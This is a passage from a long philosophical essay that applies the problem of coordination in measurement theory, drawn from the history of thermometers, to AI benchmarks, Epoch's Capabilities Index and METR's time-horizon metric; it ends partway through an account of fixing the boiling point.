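# The problem of coordination and circularity in validating AI capability measures

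## The problem of knowing what an instrument measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. They take a model's score to indicate a capability, something the model can do, such as write working code or reason about causes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes predictive benchmarking as the central evaluation strategy in machine learning, in which a new method gains acceptance largely by beating the previous best score. But a score is only a count of correct answers. To know that this count indicates a capability, researchers seem to need to know already what the models can do, and they built the benchmark because they lacked that knowledge.

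Philosophers of science use "the problem of coordination" to mean the difficulty of linking a quantity term, such as "temperature" or "reasoning ability", to a measuring procedure when nobody can fix either one without the other. They developed the idea mainly by studying thermometers. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) lists some of what scientists had to settle before anyone could put a number on how hot something was: what could count as a fixed point, how to compare one instrument with another, and how to extend the scale into regions where familiar thermometers stopped working.

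### Four steps

The philosopher Hasok Chang states the difficulty most sharply in his book *Inventing Temperature*, where he calls it "the problem of nomic measurement" ("nomic" means having to do with laws). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, reduces the problem to four steps, given here for temperature:

1. Someone wants to measure a quantity X, the temperature of a bath of water.
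2. Nobody can observe X directly, so the person infers it from something observable, Y, the height of a column of liquid in a glass tube.
3. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y: X = f(Y).
4. No experiment can reveal or test the form of f, because the experimenter would need values of Y paired with values of X, and the values of X are what is missing.

The fourth step can look like a quibble until one sees real instruments side by side. Take three thermometers, filled with mercury, alcohol and water. Their maker marks each at 0 in melting ice and at 100 in boiling water, then divides the distance between the marks into a hundred equal parts. The three have to match at the two ends. The NYU notes reproduce Chang's figures for what happens in between:

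| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The maker who divides each tube into equal parts assumes that the liquid inside expands by equal amounts for equal rises in temperature. At most one of the three assumptions can be true. To find out which, one would bring a bath to exactly 50 and see which column stands at 50, but that requires a way of knowing that the bath is at 50. In the eighteenth century, De Luc tried to produce this temperature by mixing equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water. The mixture reaches 50 only if water needs the same heat for every degree, and testing that assumption also requires a thermometer.

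Everyday calibration avoids this problem because a trusted instrument already exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* discusses an experimenter who uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. This looks circular because the thermometer itself works by expansion, but the experimenter can check it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, whose operation does not depend on the law being tested. The four steps cause trouble before a trusted instrument exists, or when every candidate rests on an untested assumption.

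### The same steps for a benchmark

A hypothetical research group publishes a new test of causal reasoning, which it defines as working out what would happen if someone intervened, as opposed to knowing which things usually occur together. One question describes a barometer whose needle drops before storms, and asks whether pushing the needle down by hand makes a storm more likely. Of the three models the group tests, model A gets 27 percent of the questions right, model B 50 percent and model C 88 percent. The group can support the test only by pointing out that its scores correlate with scores on older tests, and that the ranking fits the impressions reported by testers who have spent time with the models. It has no criterion, which is the term in testing for an outcome outside the test that the scores should predict.

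Here X is the capability for causal reasoning and Y is the percentage of correct answers. The law f would convert a percentage into an amount of the capability. Benchmark authors rarely write this law down, but anyone who reads 88 percent as "better at causal reasoning than 50 percent" has assumed something about its shape. To test the law, the group would need some models whose causal reasoning it knew from another source. The older tests could supply that knowledge only if someone had already overcome the problem in the fourth step for those tests. A tester's impression is also based on a model's answers to whatever the tester happened to ask, so it also needs a law connecting it to the capability.

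Language models are always tested through a harness, the software that supplies the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules. Changing the harness can change the score even when the model stays the same. Philosophers of measurement distinguish between readings and outcomes. A reading is the final state of the instrument, such as a digit on a display or a mark on a questionnaire, while an outcome is a claim about the object being measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the same readings can lead to different outcomes, depending on which outside influences the investigator takes into account and what statistical assumptions go into the analysis. The difficulty lies in inferring an outcome, such as "Model C is good at causal reasoning", from a reading, such as "88 percent with this harness".

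### A circle of meaning and a circle of evidence

Two different circles are at work in the four steps, and people who argue about benchmarks often slide between them.

One problem concerns meaning. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *The Problem of Coordination*, observes that nobody can answer "what counts as a measurement of X?" and "what is X?" independently of each other. In the invented test, it is unclear whether the barometer question calls on causal reasoning or on knowing what a barometer is, and whether the concept should include assigning blame for an accident or designing an experiment. The test's designers will choose questions to fit a definition, and when a critic challenges the definition, they will point to the sort of question they had in mind. Psychologists call an attribute like causal reasoning a construct, meaning something that nobody observes directly and that a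 test's designers want the test to measure. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, finds a similar difficulty in questionnaires on well-being, where researchers can ask whether the questionnaires measure what they should, and also whether to define well-being by whichever questionnaires correlate best.

The other circle concerns evidence, and it would remain even if everybody agreed on what causal reasoning means. Suppose the field defines it as the ability to answer questions correctly about interventions in systems that a model did not see in training. Scores may still not track that ability. The barometer is a stock example, so model C may have seen the answer many times in its training data. Model A may work out the right answers but lose marks for putting them in the wrong format. Correcting for either problem requires a theory of how memory, format and reasoning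 each contribute to a score, and the evidence for such a theory will consist largely of scores. Tal describes the same loop for mass. Testing a theory of mass requires reliable measurements, but checking that they are reliable requires knowing how mass relates to force and motion.

Success with the evidence does not settle the meaning either. Designers of questionnaires often use the Rasch model, which ties the probability p of a correct answer to the person's ability θ and the difficulty b of the question:

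ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

A curve of this kind, which turns ability minus difficulty into an expected score, is a link function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even when the answers to a questionnaire fit the curve very well, the fit does not determine what the questionnaire measures. So a benchmark's developers could have an orderly, repeatable relation between scores and some number θ and still be unable to say what θ measures.

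### Three claims that a score may support

Someone who cites a benchmark score may be making any of three claims, each stronger than the last. The weakest is that the score reflects the intended capability, so that differences in causal reasoning, for example, tend to cause differences in score. The second is that the scores also rank models correctly by that capability. This requires only an ordinal scale, such as the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10 but does not imply that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 8 to 9. The strongest claim is that equal differences in score correspond to equal differences in capability, which would make the scores an interval scale, like degrees Celsius.

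An interval scale must also get the order right, but otherwise one of these claims can be true while another is false. A general knowledge quiz might rank models A, B and C correctly for causal reasoning because better-trained models do better at both. The quiz would still not measure causal reasoning, as people would discover if somebody trained a small model only on causal problems. Conversely, a test that does draw on causal reasoning can misorder two closely matched models if one has trouble with the answer format.

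Sherry (2011) makes the corresponding distinction for temperature: thermoscopes register only which of two things is hotter, while thermometers register how much hotter. On his account the distinction became possible through the work of Joseph Black around 1760. The table of liquids shows how far apart order and amount can be. All three columns rise from each row to the next, so the three instruments put those five baths in the same order. They give different answers about the gaps. From the second row to the third and from the third to the fourth, mercury rises by 25 both times, alcohol by 22 and then 26, water by 21 and then 31. (Even order is not safe with water, which shrinks slightly as it warms from 0 to about 4 degrees, so that just above freezing the column falls while the bath gets hotter.)

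In the invented test, model B leads A by 23 points and C leads B by 38, so the second gap is about 1.7 times the first. If we assume that all the questions are equally hard and convert the same scores with the Rasch link function, the three abilities are −0.99, 0 and 1.99, and the second gap is twice the first. A different curve would give a different ratio, and the three percentages are no basis for choosing between curves. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a mature science of AI measurement should include formal criteria for when numerical scales meaningfully represent a capability. How urgently such criteria are needed depends on how the scores are used. A buyer who wants the best of three models needs only the order, but someone who claims that progress sped up between B and C is relying on the sizes of the gaps.

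### Why running the test again does not help

Collecting more data can resolve doubts about how much of a score is due to chance. If the invented test has 400 independent questions, a score of 50 percent has a standard error of 2.5 points. With 1,600 similar questions, the standard error falls to 1.25 points. Running the same questions repeatedly also averages out the luck in a model's answers. A single score can be written as Y = T + e, where T is the score the model would average over endless testing and e is chance. The typical size of e shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials, so with enough trials the authors can estimate T as precisely as they like.

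They wanted X, and the law from the third step that connects T with X does not depend on the number of trials. Someone who reads the water thermometer a thousand times in the bath where mercury stands at 50 will get 26 with a very small margin of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that averaging a series of measurements does not remove a bias they all share. Likewise, if model C has memorised the barometer question, it will tend to get it right on every run.

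Using a different type of instrument can reveal problems that repeating a measurement does not. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) notes that in physical measurement, when two devices disagree by an amount that depends on the quantity itself, the disagreement counts as a failure of measurement, not as noise. The mercury and water thermometers disagree in this way. Their readings differ by 20 degrees in the second row of the table, 24 in the third and 18 in the fourth, but match at the ends. At least one of the two assumed laws must therefore be wrong, though the disagreement does not show which.

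In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) argued that researchers should treat a benchmark dataset as an instrument and report its precision (how much repeated measurements vary) and its resolution (the smallest change it can detect), as scientists in other fields do. Researchers who did this would know whether the gap between two models' scores exceeds the noise, but they could still be wrong about which property the scores measure.

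### What benchmark authors do at present

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of language model benchmarks, provides the best evidence on current practice. The review began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened out articles that did not present a new benchmark or that needed audio or video, which left 522. In a check on 50 articles, this screen kept eight of the nine that a human reader would have kept. Twenty-nine experts went through the 522 by hand and kept 445. One expert per article then answered a common list of questions about what the benchmark measures, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its authors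 make. A second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories.

The reviewers found that 78.2 percent of the articles define what they set out to measure, but judged 47.8 percent of those definitions to be contested. Only about two in five articles therefore give a widely agreed definition. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, an essay for general readers, Bean, Hafner and colleagues wrote that about half of the articles gave no clear definition. That is consistent with the review only if many of the contested definitions count as unclear.

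The 78.2 percent figure is less reliable than its precision suggests. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and they agreed on whether a paper defines what it measures only 53.7 percent of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.07, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average across all the questions was 0.52. Even experts with a codebook had trouble judging consistently whether a paper defines its target. The figure also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which are influential.

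Even when a definition exists, people can make claims that go beyond it. Bean and colleagues find that GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, is generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school math questions. They want more clarity when people extend the interpretation from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". Under the narrower interpretation, the task is nearly the same as the thing measured, so there is little room for either circle. Most of the interest in benchmark scores, however, is in the broader interpretations.

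Just over half of the articles (53.4 percent) offer some evidence of validity. The reviewers applied a broad standard, accepting an argument that the tasks come from real work or that the design captures what users want. Agreement in the double coding was again low, at 53.7 percent, or 0.31 after correction for chance. Only 16 percent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most did not address noise, the part of the problem that more data can solve.

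Of the articles, 35.2 percent compare their results with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, which is the sort of support the invented test has. The review also reports that 31.2 percent make a comparison with a more realistic setting, but the detailed tally in its appendix shows that far fewer do. The reviewers gave credit in 119 cases because the benchmark was itself realistic, and in only 23 because the article compared its scores with results from a setting closer to real use.

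## The view that scales are chosen by convention

The physicist Ernst Mach argued in 1896 that there is no fact to discover about which, if any, of the three thermometer liquids expands evenly. Liquids expand at different rates when heated, and their expansions are not linearly related, so anyone who calls an expansion "even" has to say what it is even compared with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mach held that the idea of equal temperature intervals has no definite application until scientists choose a standard liquid. He called a rule chosen in this way a "principle of coordination".

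The figures for mercury and alcohol can be read with either liquid as the standard. As mercury rises through four stages of 25 divisions each, alcohol rises by 22, 22, 26 and 30. A scientist who adopts mercury as the standard will conclude that alcohol expands faster as it warms. A colleague who adopts alcohol will conclude that mercury expands more slowly as it warms, by 1.14 divisions for each division of alcohol in the first two stages, then 0.96, then 0.83. Each can describe every reading and predict what the other will see. If Mach is right, they disagree only about how to record the readings.

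The mathematician Henri Poincaré treated time in the same way. People cannot compare one hour directly with the next, so they rely on a process that they take to repeat evenly, such as a swinging pendulum. When two such processes give different results, people have to choose which one to trust. Poincaré held that an unconscious preference for simple descriptions guides this choice, and that no fact about nature forces it. Some choices are still better than others. Someone who measured time by his own pulse, for example, would have to say that the planets speed up whenever his heart slows.

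### Reichenbach's rod and Bridgman's operations

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the idea two forms, seven years apart. In a 1920 book on relativity, he held that a physical theory needs coordinating principles before anyone can identify or measure its quantities. Experimenters cannot simply test these principles, because their experiments already rely on them, but scientists can still revise them. Reichenbach thought that work relying on an old principle could lead to a new one without contradiction, as long as the old one stayed approximately true in simple cases. Padovani (2015), in *Measurement, coordination, and the relativized a priori*, treats measurement procedures as central to this early account and finds that later writing on such principles hardly mentions these procedures.

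By 1927 Reichenbach was writing about coordinative definitions, which are stipulations that tie a theoretical term to a physical procedure. His example is the statement that a measuring rod keeps its length when it is moved. Comparing the rod with a second one carried alongside it cannot verify this, because a universal force that changed the length of every object in the same proportion would leave the two rods matching. No other object would reveal the change either. Heat, by contrast, can be detected by comparing rods of different materials, because it lengthens copper more than steel. Since Reichenbach held that a statement nobody could ever verify is neither true nor false, he concluded that the statement about the rod is an arbitrary rule for using the words "equal length".

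The physicist Percy Bridgman went further in the same year, holding that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations people use to measure it. Length measured with rulers and length measured by timing electromagnetic pulses are then, strictly speaking, two concepts. Bridgman allowed scientists to use one name for both as long as the results agree within experimental error, but he wanted them to check the agreement again whenever they extend a concept into a new domain. For Reichenbach, by contrast, a coordinative definition gives only part of a term's meaning and supplements the ordinary definition through other terms.

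If the group with the invented test of causal reasoning adopts Bridgman's position, "causal reasoning" means doing well on these questions with this harness, and a critic who asks whether the test measures causal reasoning has misunderstood the word. Both circles disappear, because the concept is defined by the procedure and no law linking score to capability needs evidence. Few people would be content with that. On Reichenbach's later view, the group could keep its ordinary definition of causal reasoning as working out the effects of interventions, and stipulate only what no evidence could settle, such as which gaps between models count as equal. This position is more defensible, and two prominent measures of AI progress are its best example.

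### An index and a time horizon

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index, on which the best models' scores have risen roughly in a straight line. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, publishes a "time horizon" for models, which has risen exponentially. Readers who compare the two charts may wonder whether AI progress is steady or accelerating. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the charts are essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither axis measures AI capability.

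Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and looked for numbers that would reproduce those scores through one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the Rasch curve with a slope α added, where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50 percent. Each benchmark has its own slope, which determines how sharply it separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more index points to raise its expected score from 20 to 80 percent. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities,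 difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or training budgets.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. One can add the same number to every C and every D, or double them all and halve the slopes, without changing any prediction. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a similar index to adjust the price of AI services for quality, anchors its scale to GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. These choices are conventions, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and they are harmless because they don't change the ratios between gaps.

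METR starts from people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. METR has professional engineers attempt each task, typically about four times, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 29 percent of the tasks it could not get a valid measurement and uses an expert's value instead. Models then attempt the same tasks several times each. For every model METR fits a curve that gives its chance of success p on a task that takes a human t minutes:

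ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·log₂ t

The time horizon h is the task length at which the curve passes through 50 percent. There the left side is zero, so a = b·log₂ h, and the equation becomes

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b·(log₂ h − log₂ t)

This equation has the same form as the index's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people on the tasks, while Epoch infers it from the models' scores.

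METR's headline number is h and not log h. According to the figures from METR that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses, the longest horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days since 2023. In minutes that is an exponential. In log₂ h it is a line that rises by 1.9 units a year over the whole period and by 2.8 a year since 2023. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier of their index rises by about 0.55 units a year, also close to a line. They fitted a conversion between the two, using about 60 percent of the models that had both numbers and checking it on the rest:

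horizon = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

The fit is good, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would mean that the index determines the log of the horizon exactly). GPT-4's index value of 1.60 converts to a horizon of about 4 minutes, the same figure that Nguyen and Fithian quote.

Changing the axis changes where o1-mini falls between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On the original index, o1-mini in its "high" setting scores 2.16, about halfway between the two. Converted to time horizons, the scores are roughly 4 minutes for GPT-4, 30 for o1-mini and 181 for GPT-5, which puts o1-mini only 15 percent of the way along. A reader would therefore get different answers from the two charts about whether most of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came before or after o1-mini, even though both charts rest on much the same facts about which models do better at which tasks.

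A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index's announcement on the forum LessWrong, argued that if AI progress is linear, the index is much more likely to show it than the log of the time horizon is, because the index draws on more data of more kinds. The breadth of the data does help in ranking models. But a conventionalist would object that progress can be linear only relative to a scale, and the argument doesn't specify one.

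### How much the curve decides

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It also warns that other things people care about need not be linear in index points, and that absolute values mean nothing alone. Lewis traces the equality of those two rises to the link function, the curve σ.

In the invented test, the logistic curve made the gap between B and C twice the gap between A and B. Other curves give different ratios for the same scores (27, 50 and 88 percent), as we can see by setting α to 1 and finding the value of C − D that would produce each score. The complementary log-log curve, 1 − e^(−e^x), also rises smoothly from 0 to 100 percent, but it rises slowly near 0 and approaches 100 quickly. It puts the gain from A to B at about 0.8 units and the gain from B to C at about 1.1. Its mirror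 image, e^(−e^(−x)), gives gains of about 0.6 and 1.7.

| Assumed relation | A to B | B to C | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, clipped at 0 and 100 percent | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1.7 |
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Its mirror image | 0.64 | 1.69 | 2.7 |
| Logistic, with capability written as e^C | 0.63 | 6.33 | 10.0 |

The units differ from row to row, so only the last column can be compared across rows. C beats B and B beats A in every row, but the share of the progress that came in the second step, from B to C, varies.

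None of these curves is perverse. The complementary log-log curve suits questions that a model gets right if any one of several independent ideas works out. Its mirror image suits tasks that a model completes only if it makes no mistake anywhere. The last row needs no new curve at all. Write S for e^C and T for e^D, and with α = 1 the logistic equation turns into

score = S / (S + T)

which predicts exactly the same scores and is, if anything, simpler. Poincaré's appeal to simplicity therefore cannot choose between a scale on which C's lead over B is twice B's lead over A and one on which it is ten times as large. Nor can it say whether the frontier of Epoch's index is rising in a line. An increase of 0.55 a year in C is growth of about 73 percent a year in S.

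The order of models changes much less. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and calls the logistic curve "a convenient functional form". It also tried an alternative in which the chance of success decays exponentially with human working time, which amounts to the mirror-image curve in the table. The two methods produced closely matching rankings and horizons of comparable size. *Messier* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to a different collection of results, and its ranking of 74 models had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the ranking on Epoch's index. It compared ranks rather than values because the mix of benchmarks was different.

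Scores on a single benchmark cannot show which curve is right, because any rising curve will fit them if one is free to place the models along the axis. Scores on many benchmarks provide more evidence. Ho and colleagues fitted their data with both a logistic curve and a clipped straight line, then tested how well each predicted scores left out of the fit. The straight line reached an R² of 0.868 and the logistic curve 0.864, while two other standard measures of fit slightly favoured the logistic. Lewis recounts a more encouraging case from chess. The designers of its rating system first assumed a curve based on the normal distribution, but later changed to the logistic because weaker players beat strong ones more often than the old curve predicted. The evidence came from games between very unequal opponents. Lewis thinks that AI benchmark scores are too noisy at the corresponding extremes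 to help much in practice.

Even perfect data could not decide between curves without a further assumption. Epoch's method assumes that the curve has the same shape on every benchmark, apart from a shift and a stretch. This assumption plays the same role as Reichenbach's rod. Suppose we replace every capability C with g(C) and every difficulty D with g(D), where g is any increasing function, and redraw the curves to match. The predicted scores stay the same, just as rods still match under the universal force, but the gaps between models can now be any size. Only the curves' common shape is lost. As Lewis points out, statisticians who drop this assumption can still recover the order of the models, but not the intervals between them.

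The choice of scale matters a great deal to claims that progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues found a break in their index in April 2024, after which the frontier rose 1.95 times as fast as before. Lewis suggests that the benchmarks may have changed instead. Those released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as the older ones, and many of them test the mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning at which the newer models are strong. METR's suite joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and its trend steepens close to the join. Lewis grants that this is far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if the models really had accelerated and the index had measured it correctly. The method for detecting breaks is also prone to false positives. When Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration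 in 38 percent of cases on average.

### Human working time as a natural unit

A critic of conventionalism can answer that METR's scale is not conventional in this way, because its unit is the hour. Time has a true zero, two hours are twice as long as one, and timing a person on a task does not require assuming a link function. The critic may conclude that if any scale of AI capability has natural units, the time horizon does, and that its exponential growth is therefore a discovery rather than a result of the choice of scale.

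There is something to this. Lewis himself counts it as an empirical finding, and not a stipulation, that the models' success rates fall off in a regular way with the log of human time. But the reply needs more than a real unit for the tasks. It needs equal steps in human time to be equal steps for the models, at least on a log scale, and Nguyen and Fithian tested this. They took METR's data on 26 models and replaced log₂ t in the equation by a flexible function of it:

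ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·f(log₂ t)

The function f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. It is the same for all the models, and it can bend but never decrease. If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line. It nearly is for most of the range, but between about 2 and 30 minutes it is almost flat. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold. Allowing f to bend also gave better predictions on tasks left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially over time, since the calculation does not use release dates.

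A conventionalist can declare that difficulty is the log of human time. But every model's success curve then has a flat stretch at the same place, with no known explanation. Similarly, someone who defined time by his own pulse would find other processes speeding up and slowing down together for no apparent reason. On these 228 tasks, using human time as the unit is incompatible with success curves of one simple shape, and this is a fact about the models, not a choice.

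Measured task times also depend on who is timed. Lewis cites METR's finding that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as hired testers on tasks from its own code. If the same people had timed every task, using a faster group would divide all the times by a constant and leave the doubling time unchanged. In practice, different people timed different tasks, which Lewis expects to preserve the general shape of the curve but badly distort the absolute values. He also proposes that the exponential may come from the human times. Studies of human test-taking find that completion times spread out on a log scale, and that a more able person takes a constant fraction of a less able person's time. If human time grows exponentially with task difficulty, a model that can handle steadily harder tasks will have an exponentially growing horizon.

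Lewis's most memorable argument compares Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, 4.6, which have horizons of 293 and 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to the horizon, that one version update was a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing that led up to Opus 4.5. Any exponential has this property, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth put together. It is less clear whether the example counts against the horizon. It persuades only someone who already has a rough idea of how far apart the models are, and a strict conventionalist has no grounds for such an idea.

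*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) proposes another candidate for a natural unit besides time, measuring difficulty in bits. Each problem asks for the continuation of a sequence. Its difficulty is the information needed to state the rule behind the sequence, given what the solver has seen, plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to apply the rule. Each extra bit doubles the search for the rule. Across twelve models, success fell as the bits rose (a rank correlation of −0.79), and the resulting abilities agreed fairly well with Epoch's index (0.76). This scale has a true zero and does not require anyone to have solved the problem before, but somebody must pick a language model as the reference machine for measuring the rule's information. Counting search steps instead of bits also turns every straight line on the scale into an exponential, so somebody still has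 to choose between the two charts.

### Whether a chosen standard can be wrong

Philosophers had largely abandoned the strict versions of the view long before anyone applied them to AI. One objection is that the strict versions make measuring procedures automatically reliable. If temperature is whatever the mercury thermometer shows, the mercury thermometer cannot be wrong about temperature, and it is hard to explain how scientists could be reducing its errors. Conventionalists can answer that this is true only of the standard. Other thermometers can still be wrong, and a reading from a mercury thermometer with a cracked tube doesn't count, because the defining procedure hasn't been carried out.

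The answer works less well for benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that some well-known ones have high error rates, and auditors have found questions whose official answers are wrong. Unlike a crack in the tube, an answer key is part of the procedure, so everyone who runs the benchmark correctly will use it. If the procedure defined the capability, a model that correctly answered a question with a wrong official answer would show less of the capability than one that gave the official answer. Nobody in the field talks that way, and they are right not to. When people call an answer key wrong, they rely on an understanding of the subject that doesn't come from the benchmark.

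The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that operational definitions multiply concepts when science needs fewer. Under such definitions, every benchmark and every change of harness would define a separate capability. A follower of Bridgman would have to treat scores on the 38 benchmarks used by Ho and colleagues as measurements of 38 different things. Yet an index with one number per model accounts for much of the variation in those scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions have an average R² of 0.81. Bridgman allowed different measurements to share a name where their results agree, which partly accommodates this finding. His advice to watch for places where results disagree is also still useful. Claude models do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Bridgman would have expected that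 one word was being used for two concepts in these cases. However, his rule for sharing a name relies on the agreement between results without explaining it.

The view has most difficulty explaining why scientists replace their standards and regard the new ones as improvements. Physicists eventually replaced the mercury standard with William Thomson's absolute temperature, which does not depend on the behaviour of any particular liquid. If the mercury standard was correct by definition, it is hard to see why anyone thought it worse. Poincaré would answer that some conventions are more convenient than others, which is enough to explain some cases. Epoch's change from WinoGrande to two familiar models, for example, made its numbers easier to read but did not correct any error. Convenience does not explain the change in chess ratings, however, because the old curve underestimated weaker players'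 chances of winning. A conventionalist might say that the new curve was more convenient because it predicted results better, but then "convenient" includes "accurate", and the choice of curve was hardly free.

Lewis is sceptical about scales, but he also stops short of saying that the choice is free. Defining musicianship as the speed at which someone plays the notes would be wrong even if everyone agreed to it. By the same reasoning, AI capability is closer to being linear in Epoch's index than in the index raised to the 250th power. People can even rank some differences by size. Most would say, for example, that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. Such judgements rule out absurd scales, but they don't come close to settling the choice between ratios of 1.4, 2.0 and 2.7, where a stipulation is legitimate.

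A more moderate operationalism accepts most of these objections. S. S. Stevens, who promoted operationalism in psychology, insisted that psychological terms need definite, concrete operations behind them. But he thought operational definitions could be improved in light of new findings, which suggests, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that he took the attributes to exist independently of the definitions. On this reading, an operational definition is a rule of method that requires researchers to state which procedure they are using a word for, so that others can repeat the procedure and find where it fails.

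If the group with the causal reasoning test accepted the moderate version, it would report scores for "causal reasoning, as measured by these questions with this harness" and name the link function behind any statement about the size of a gap. It would repeat the calculation with one or two other link functions. If C's lead over B remained larger than B's lead over A, as it does in all five rows of the table, the group could say so with some confidence, but it would not say that the lead was twice as large. It would also expect to change the questions, and would then have to explain why the revised test is better than the old one, when the scores that prompted the revision came from the old one.

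## The view that concept and instrument are corrected together

Hasok Chang and Bas van Fraassen accept that the circle is real but deny that it is vicious, because people have always used old instruments to develop better ones. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang recalls that he was completely stuck on this circle. His solution was to start with a thermometer whose accuracy nobody can confirm, treat it as the standard for now, study heat with it, and then use the results to correct the thermometer.

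Stated this briefly, the view could be used to justify almost any procedure. Whether it solves the problem depends on what each stage in the history of thermometry took for granted and how its results could count against those assumptions.

### Hands and thermoscopes

People first judged temperature by touch. Anyone who calls one bath warmer than another assumes that the feeling varies with some property of the water. Later, people made thermoscopes, which were glass tubes of liquid with no numbers on them. Their only evidence for trusting these instruments was that the liquid rose when things felt warmer and fell when they felt colder.

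Yet early users of the thermoscope soon trusted it over their own hands. Chang describes an old experiment in which someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water. The lukewarm water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope in it gives a single reading. Similarly, someone who shivers while the thermoscope's reading stays the same will conclude that he has a fever, not that the room has cooled.

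People can use the thermoscope to correct touch without undermining their reason for trusting it. They first trusted it because it agreed with their hands in easy cases, such as ice against boiling water, and they still trust their hands in those cases. They would have thrown away a thermoscope that put ice above boiling water. People can also find errors in touch without any instrument, since two hands that disagree about the same water cannot both be right.

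### Ice, steam and melting butter

Makers could not compare readings from different thermoscopes without fixed points, which are situations that always have the same temperature. The Encyclopaedia Britannica of 1860 describes early Florentine thermometers whose makers used the cold of snow and ice for the bottom of the scale and, for the top, the greatest summer heat of Florence, which varies from year to year. According to the Encyclopaedia Britannica of 1842, Robert Boyle proposed the freezing point of aniseed oil and Edmond Halley proposed the air of a deep pit. *Eighteenth-Century Development of Temperature Scales* reports that by the early eighteenth century thermometers had scales of anywhere from 50 to 300 degrees, and that some makers calibrated them on the melting point of butter.

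A thermoscope can show that a point is fixed before anyone has a thermometer, because the liquid only has to return to the same scratch on the glass each time. This step assumed that a single tube gives repeatable results, which is a much weaker assumption than that its liquid expands evenly. The thermoscope could correct beliefs about the fixed points, including the belief, common at the time, that water freezes at different temperatures in different climates.

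The boiling point was harder to fix. Thermometer makers could allow for the effect of air pressure, but the temperature of boiling water also varied at a fixed pressure. *The Problem of Coordination*, a 2025 preprint with the same title as van Fraassen's chapter, retells Chang's account of what happened next. De Luc carefully removed the air from his water, hoping to find the true boiling point, but the water then heated far past its usual boiling point before it boiled. A Royal Society committee on the fixed points, set up in 1776 with Henry Cavendish as chair and De Luc as a member, worked out how to get the same result every time.

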